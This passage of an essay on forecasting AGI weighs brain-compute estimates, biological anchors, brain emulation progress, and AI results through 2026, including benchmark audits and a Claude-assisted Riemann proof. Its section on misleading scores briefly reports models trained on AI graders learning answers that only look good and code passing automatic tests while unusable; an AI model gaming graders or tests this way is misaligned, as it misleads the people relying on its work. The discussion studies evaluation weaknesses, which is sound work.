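The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. Factors of 10, 10 and 100 make a factor of 10,000. The range would be far wider if Carlsmith had not already decided how much detail matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second if modeling whole groups of neurons were enough, but 10⁴³ if the simulation had to follow single molecules. Carlsmith reasoned that what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's work only through the signals the cell sends out, so a model can leave out most of the chemistry as long as it gets the signals right.

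Carlsmith also checked the result against other methods. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Physics suggests an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the computing needed to match the brain exceeds limits of this kind, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

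He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the experts he interviewed may have favoured low figures, and that neuroscientists' understanding of how the brain processes information is extremely limited. In one study he cites, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe every signal. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information. Because the methods failed on a chip that engineers fully understand, they may also mislead researchers about brains.

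### How complicated a single neuron is

The low end of Carlsmith's range depends on neurons being fairly simple. In the simplest common model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how far a realistic neuron departs from this model by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate the neuron. A network with only one hidden unit was enough to imitate the simple model.

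They then used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. They sent random patterns of spikes to its synapses and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether it would fire. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it did not, this network rated the first as more likely to contain a spike about 99% of the time. ELSC, the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the three worked, says in *In the Spotlight* that one cortical neuron is equivalent to around 600 to 900 artificial ones.

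Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to an input depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effects from the simulation, they could imitate the neuron using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons needed as much, the total would be 2 × 10²¹, or 20,000 times the top of his range. He took this as a sign that neurons might be more complicated than his estimate allows, but he suspected that a smaller network could do the same job.

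He was right. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with some of a neuron's features, such as internal quantities that fade slowly after each input. It used about 53,000 adjustable numbers to match the same simulated neuron, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a dendrite does, needed only about 8,000. Much of the neuron's apparent complexity therefore came from using an unsuitable network to imitate it.

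If each of those 8,000 numbers requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a neuron requires 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP per second and 10¹¹ neurons require 1.6 × 10¹⁸. This rough figure is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and it is probably too high for the whole brain, because more than half of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only about four dendrites each. But both groups imitated a simulation, and a living neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out.

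Predicting every spike may also be unnecessary. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Likewise, predicting a neuron may take a large network even if the neuron does something quite simple. Beniaguev's group proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for much higher estimates would be strong.

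### Dettmers and the limits of hardware

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers had already argued for a much higher figure for the brain, about 10²¹ FLOP per second, in the blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (Dettmers, 2015). He pointed out that dendrites can produce their own spikes, and concluded that a single neuron works much like a whole convolutional network. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out most of what proteins and genes do inside each cell. Based on this estimate and the limits of computer hardware, he thought machines were unlikely to bring about a singularity this century.

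Some of Dettmers's inputs look too high. He gave the average neuron's firing rate as about 200 spikes per second, at least 200 times the rate Carlsmith inferred from the brain's energy supply. A deeper problem is that a lower bound on the brain's activity is not a lower bound on the computing needed to do its work. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, for example, takes vastly more operations than adding two numbers. The forum post *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* disputes Dettmers's claim that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ FLOP per second. In December 2025 its author reported being more confident than ever in the main argument.

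In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers has since argued from what he calls the physical reality of computation. According to the episode notes for FirstMark's podcast debate *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he thinks the chips used for AI will not improve meaningfully because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of moving data in and out of memory. His opponent was Dan Fu, a vice president at Together AI, which sells access to such chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu replied that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude.

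How much a hardware limit matters depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, roughly Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. If he is right, engineers already have hardware as powerful as the brain, and better chips would only make it cheaper. If the figure is 10²¹, matching one brain would take a million of these chips, and an end to hardware progress would be a serious obstacle. Dettmers's argument about chips can therefore rule out AGI only if the brain's computing power is close to his estimate.

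### The lifetime anchor

Running a system takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. To estimate what training an AGI might take, forecasters treat a human upbringing as the brain's training run. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so with Carlsmith's central figure the *lifetime anchor* is

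10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

His full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶. Counting only the first 18 years would nearly halve these figures, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

AI companies have already passed the central figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in 2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 (released in 2025). The table compares these estimates with the anchor under different assumptions about the brain.

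| Brain's FLOP per second | Lifetime anchor | GPT-4 as a multiple of it | Grok 4 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (his central figure) | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of his range) | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

AGI did not appear when training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP. In spring 2026, three years after GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still thought AGI was more likely to come after 2040 than before. But this doesn't show what was missing. The brain may do more computing than Carlsmith thought, or gradient descent may learn less from each operation than the brain does. A newborn also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the lifetime anchor leaves out. Or the networks may lack something that no amount of computing would supply, as Deutsch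 argues.

Passing the anchor weakened one argument for late dates. In 2012 a critic could have said that nobody would be able to afford a brain's worth of training for decades. On Carlsmith's figures this is no longer true, so a critic who accepts them has to argue that the methods or the data are inadequate. The new systems also had much broader abilities than earlier ones, as someone who thought computing power was important would have expected. Kokotajlo's comparison with engine power and flight allowed a few years to work out the remaining details, so he isn't refuted by the fact that GPT-4 wasn't an AGI, although every further year without one counts against his view.

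### Whether biological anchors can date anything

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to build the best-known forecast of this kind. She wanted to estimate when *transformative* AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six and weighted each.

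She gave the lifetime anchor only about 5%. She gave 10% to an anchor based on all the computing done by nervous systems over evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP, and another 10% to one based on the amount of information in the human genome. The other three, with about 65% between them, assumed a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. They differed in how much training the network would need, depending on whether it could learn from feedback within seconds or had to wait much longer to find out whether it had done well. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

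Cotra then forecast how quickly computing would become cheaper, how far better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, and how much companies would spend. Combining these gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved this date to about 2040 because she had changed her view of AI, including how much training it would need, rather than her estimate of the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 essay that biological comparisons of this kind never work. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts the brain uses. Brains and machines use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he thought the same was true of computing. He also denied that AGI requires a fixed number of FLOP. He argued that the better researchers understand intelligence, the less computing they need, so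 the requirement keeps falling by an amount that nobody can predict from studying the brain. As a warning, he cited Moravec's 1988 forecast that supercomputers would match human intelligence by 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to set bounds on the date rather than pick one. This answers part of the objection. If a crude method would work with 10³⁰ FLOP, a better one can only bring the date forward, so an anchor can serve as a rough upper bound. But the bound assumes that some known method would work at that scale, which nobody has shown. Cotra's median date depends even more on this assumption, since she had to decide how likely each anchor was to be right.

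Yudkowsky's objection, like Myers's doubt about Kurzweil's dates, counts against late dates as well as early ones. Yudkowsky admitted that his own behaviour suggested a median date well before 2050.

### How far copying a brain has got

Chalmers's emulation argument depends on somebody eventually copying a brain. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". The following year the journalist John Horgan mocked the promise in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. He noted that neither Markram's simulation nor a rival "cat brain" from IBM had any senses or muscles, and that their activity resembled a brain asleep or having a seizure. He thought neuroscientists did not know what a simulation had to include.

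Horgan's doubts about the date proved correct. In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The EU-funded Human Brain Project, which Markram proposed, ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Markram's failure is only weak evidence about AI built by other methods.

Neuroscientists have made faster progress with wiring maps. To make one, they cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. In 1986 they finished the first map of a whole nervous system, that of a tiny worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 another collaboration mapped a cubic millimetre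 of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. That piece has about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and the researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons before mapping it.

The worm's map supports Allen and Greaves's warning that a scan does not show how each part behaves. More than thirty years after the map was published, Horgan's complaint still applied to this animal, which has 302 neurons. A researcher trying to simulate it told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. The map leaves out how strongly each neuron affects the next and how chemical signals change the whole circuit, and these gaps were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

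Models of the fly brain have given more encouraging results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from the wiring map, using very simple model neurons. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, started from the wiring of the fly's visual system and used gradient descent to set the unknown connection strengths so that the network could detect motion. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. For some tasks, a wiring map and a known purpose can make up for missing measurements. This supports Carlsmith's view that a useful model can leave out most of a cell's chemistry, although both tasks were simple and neuroscientists already knew what the circuits were for.

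In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. The simulation showed that computers can handle a model of this size, but not that the simulated cortex could do what a real one does. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The company called this an emulation, but separate software turned the brain model's signals into leg movements, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the model had captured how a fly controls its body.

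Neuroscientists expect brain emulation to take a long time. In a survey of 312 of them, published in 2025 by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues, the median predicted dates for a successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These dates are a good reason to doubt that anyone will reach AGI soon by copying a human brain. They should hardly affect a forecast that relies on training artificial networks, because that doesn't require emulating a brain.

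## What AI systems have done and what they still cannot do

AI results from 2025 and 2026 test some of the expectations that people on different sides of this debate hold. Those who think larger networks and more training lead towards AGI would expect fast gains on many kinds of task, including ones that researchers designed to be hard for machines, while those who think an essential idea is missing would expect machines to keep failing wherever they can't draw on familiar material.

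### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026 to measure how well a system copes with something new. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

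When the ARC Prize Foundation released its game-based benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's *context*, the material it can take into account at once. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

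A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is strong evidence against the view that neural networks can't work out unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar situations in general, because developers knew the format after March and could practise on similar games. Games also respond immediately to every move, unlike many situations at work.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and use those times as the tasks' lengths. They then run an AI system on the same tasks. The system succeeds less often on longer tasks, and its *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

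In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that rate, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. METR then corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even if the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20% and left the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure unchanged, the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months.

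In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, of at least 16 hours. It warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. METR needs many tasks that the system often fails, and it has too few that are long enough. These measurements therefore don't show whether the trend has continued since the spring.

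A system with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two days at a time. If a project consisted of five 16-hour tasks in a row, and any failure ruined it, the system would complete it about 3% of the time. It would do much better if it could detect its failures and try again, which is often possible in software.

### A year of mathematics

When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven *Millennium Prize Problems* in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the problems, and they had done so without AI.

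In December 2025 AI systems were solving much less famous problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported mathematician Johannes Schmitt's claim that GPT-5 had solved one of these on its own. The claim was still awaiting peer review. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

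In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems. The problem is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that the speed can become infinite when an outside force pushes the fluid, a case the prize rules allow. Mint says this took 88 hours. The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review.

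Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that mathematicians have less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some also suspect that OpenAI relied more on other people's work than it admitted. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University asked whether the company had used drafts that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, kept in an OpenAI programming tool. OpenAI denied this. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, with no outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they had not released a data file needed to check a key step.

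In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that for large numbers this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where a function called the *zeta function* equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some easily located exceptions. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so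 checking examples could never prove it.

In August 2026 someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof. He released the note with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to the zeta function.

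Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier steps. When a check succeeds, nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, which had gone public that week. But Lean checks only the statement it is given. It would also have accepted a correct proof that the first trillion zeros lie on the line, which would have left the Riemann hypothesis open. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Reviewers used two comparison programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

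Reviewers also looked for hidden gaps. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that an author can write "sorry" in place of a step that hasn't been proved yet. Lean then lists the missing step as an extra assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a bug in the checking software, reviewers ran several independently written checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. After these checks an error is very unlikely, though some early press reports had called the claim unverified.

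### What the mathematician contributed

Alpöge chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation. He built a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, as in calculus, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

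Alpöge thought a chain of transformations called *theta lifts* might do the same job for whole numbers. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested, for example, that the chain should have about √X links when counting primes up to X, and Alpöge says it made tens of such contributions. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

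Lean can't check this account of who did what, and Alpöge's employer sells the model he praises. But his admission that he doesn't fully understand the proof is easier to believe because it is embarrassing for a mathematician. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse in a newspaper report copied in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The pair also relied on generations of earlier number theory, as Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

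On a cautious reading, an expert with Claude solved a problem that experts without it had not solved in 167 years. Nobody has shown that Claude could have done it without Alpöge, or with a less able partner, so the result is not an example of a machine surpassing mathematicians unaided. Yates (2026) goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writing that people will remember the result as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental work.

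### Where acceptance stands

In early December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". No journal had published a version for human readers, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026).

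Most of the remaining work is to understand the proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a computer is much pickier than he is, but that he did not yet understand why the theorem is true (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Others have begun working towards that understanding. Anthropic researchers released a version of only about 76,000 lines on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides to the argument. One idea in Alpöge's note is a new route to a well-known theorem of Pierre Deligne. Zhang (2026) rewrote it in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* because the available AI-generated account was "not well-polished".

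Some mathematicians object to the whole approach. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, an achievement in engineering but not in mountaineering. Her objection is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but a forecast about what machines can do concerns whether they can produce such proofs.

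### Scores that mislead

Landgrebe and Smith think that test scores have badly misled people about AI. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which leading systems scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this test in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

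These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, roughly 16% of the full set. If all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84%. Memorised answers raise a system's score above its real ability. A score of 80% could therefore come from an excellent programmer or from a weaker one that had memorised some of the answers.

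Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. The benchmark includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so the lack of memorised answers explains only part of the low scores. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect whether a model has seen test problems in training.

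Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

This is a strong argument against treating a high score on an old public test as proof of ability, but it does not explain the results in mathematics. Claude cannot have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published one, and a persuasive style does not help a proof pass a Lean check. ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games are also closer to the constantly renewed tests on which Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail.

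Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues designed a test that depends less on human ideas of intelligence. The system must find the rule behind a sequence and predict what comes next. A good answer is a short program that generates the sequence. For 010101010101, "write 01 six times" captures the pattern, while a program that lists all twelve digits does not. Some newer language models did worse on this test than older ones. Zenil suspects that developers are tuning them to look intelligent on tests built around people, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

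His results are good evidence that AI systems can improve on popular tests without getting better at finding rules. But his standard for superintelligence is flawless performance, which he agrees people don't reach either, so a machine that falls short of it isn't necessarily less intelligent than a person. He ran the test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He also told Nautilus that he now thinks the people who expect general intelligence from pattern matching and more data are more right than he had believed. He credited the recent mathematics to systems that combine language models with symbolic software, a combination he had long argued was necessary.

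### Work that no program can check

Mathematics and programming suit today's methods because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, which a perfect checker would identify. If the checker instead wrongly accepts 1% of the bad attempts, about five correct proofs and fifty wrong ones will pass, and a user who picks one of them at random has only a 9% chance of getting a correct proof. With no checker, the chance is 0.1%.

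Developers also use checkers in training. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that passed. For an essay, a business plan or a diplomatic strategy, the obvious substitute for a checker is another AI model that grades the answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which such graders favoured longer answers and were influenced by citations and formatting, whether or not the content was right. A model trained on their grades may learn to write answers that only look good.

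Research involves both engineering that a computer can test and judgements that it can't. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who judged the research, rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. These are only two cases, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question.

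METR found a similar gap in programming in August 2025, when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but when researchers read the code, they found that none of it was good enough to use as it stood. Common faults included missing documentation and too few tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the study shows that code can pass automatic tests and still need more work before it is usable.

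Understanding AI considers the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, AI could help develop better methods for tasks that are harder to test.

The Riemann proof gives his view some support. Lean could check the finished argument, but it could not have shown in advance that a chain of √X theta lifts was worth trying. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude showed some judgement about which ideas were promising. But a wrong guess in mathematics soon fails, whereas a poor decision about whom to hire may not become obvious for years.

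### Learning on the job, from little data and with hands

Critics who name a specific ability that AI lacks usually point to some aspect of learning. A trained language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry what it learns from one conversation to the next only through saved notes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy gave this lack of continual learning as one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away.

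The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new game while playing it. Its performance depends heavily on what information it can keep available, since changing the harness (the software around the model) raised the same model's score by 37 points. Good notes may be enough for many jobs, because a record of what each client wanted last month can replace a colleague's memory of it. It is less clear that notes can replace the feel for a job that an employee develops over several years, and no test lasts long enough to measure this.

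People also become competent with far less data. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, researchers trained language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. On the contest's language tests, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. So part of the usual need for data comes from the training method rather than a fixed limit of neural networks. But the tests mostly covered grammar and simple comprehension, and no model has acquired a teenager's range of abilities from as little experience as a teenager has had.

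Machines are weakest at physical work. In the BEHAVIOR challenge of late 2025, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household jobs, using 200 demonstrations of each. The winning entry earned 26% of the available points, including credit for jobs it only partly finished. Most people could do such jobs after seeing them once. This weakness matters a great deal if surpassing human intelligence includes physical work, but much less under definitions that cover only intellectual work, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

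### Tests named in advance

A test is more convincing if people set it before they know the result, because neither side can change the standard afterwards. Connes's remark about the Millennium problems was an informal test of this kind, and the Riemann proof refutes it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people valued the hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. The proof seems to make such a connection, because it applies Stepanov's idea in a setting where the idea had not worked before. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof better before they can say how much of it is new.

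In September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch whether a future model, GPT-8, would count as AGI if it worked out a theory of *quantum gravity*, which would unite Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model would also have to explain how it did so and why it had decided to work on that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed such a model would qualify. The article objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else.

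Deutsch later explained that he did not mean the kind of test engineers run on software. According to The Decoder, he thinks we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", which includes how they came to care about a problem. For him, solving quantum gravity would not be enough if someone had told the model to do it.

No system has passed this test. Quantum gravity remains unsolved, and Alpöge, not Claude, led the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The closest thing to initiative came in August when, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced the partial result without being asked, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is a small example, and it comes from the company that makes Claude.

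Deutsch's clarification also makes the test harder to apply. A language model has learned from many scientists' memoirs, so it can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem even if the account is false. An observer would need to see how the model came to work on the problem, for instance by leaving it without instructions and recording what it did. Deutsch has not said what such a record would have to contain, so a system might do a great deal of original science before he and Altman agreed that it had passed.

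### Expectations and results

| Position | What it led one to expect | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecasters such as Kokotajlo | Fast gains on many tasks, above all in programming | Fast gains in programming, unfamiliar games and mathematics, but no system that does the full range of a capable person's intellectual work |
| Allen and Greaves | Slow progress in AI software, held back by the complexity of intelligence | Fast progress without a scientific account of how the brain produces thought |
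| Deutsch | No machine that creates explanations until somebody understands creativity | By Alpöge's account, Claude supplied new ideas for a major proof, but a person had chosen the problem and the approach |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Failure on material absent from training | Success on unpublished games and an unsolved problem, but rejected results in open-ended research |
| Penrose | No ordinary computer with a mathematician's insight | A proof that no person fully understands yet, found by a person and a computer together, which does not test his argument from Gödel's theorem |
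| Critics who name a missing way of learning | Failures wherever a task depends on it | Much better learning of new rules within a session, but no demonstrated equivalent of years of learning on the job, and poor physical skill in late 2025 |
| Kelly | Machines that beat people at many things, but no single machine that beats them at everything | Very uneven abilities, as he predicted, though the list of things people do better has become shorter |

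## How a forecaster should weigh these arguments

A short calculation shows how much each kind of argument can reasonably change a forecaster's estimate of the chance that AI will surpass human intelligence within ten years. The numbers are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

### What ignorance does to a forecast

The forecaster starts with a median of 20 years, so she gives even odds that the wait will be shorter or longer. She also has to decide how uncertain she is. For dates this far off, it makes sense to think in ratios and treat a wait half as long as expected and a wait twice as long as equally large errors. A *lognormal* distribution does this because the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The spread, σ, sets the curve's width. About two thirds of the probability falls between 12 and 33 years if σ = 0.5, and between 7 and 54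 years if σ = 1.0.

The chance that AI surpasses people within *t* years is

Φ(ln(t ÷ 20) ÷ σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For ten years, ln(10 ÷ 20) is −0.693. Dividing by 0.5 gives −1.386, and about 8% of the curve lies below that point. Dividing by 1.0 leaves −0.693, and about 24% lies below it. Because the curve is symmetrical, the chance of waiting more than 40 years also rises from about 8% to 24%.

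Suppose a neuroscientist convinces the forecaster that she knows much less about the problem than she thought, and she widens her spread from 0.5 to 1.0. This triples her estimate of the chance of a very long wait, as he probably intended, but also of the chance that AI will surpass people within ten years.

The effect depends on her starting median. If it were 8 years, the same widening would lower the ten-year chance from about 67% to 59%. Greater uncertainty moves the chance towards 50%, whether it started above or below. Ignorance about the brain is therefore a good argument against being sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, but it doesn't justify being sure that it won't.

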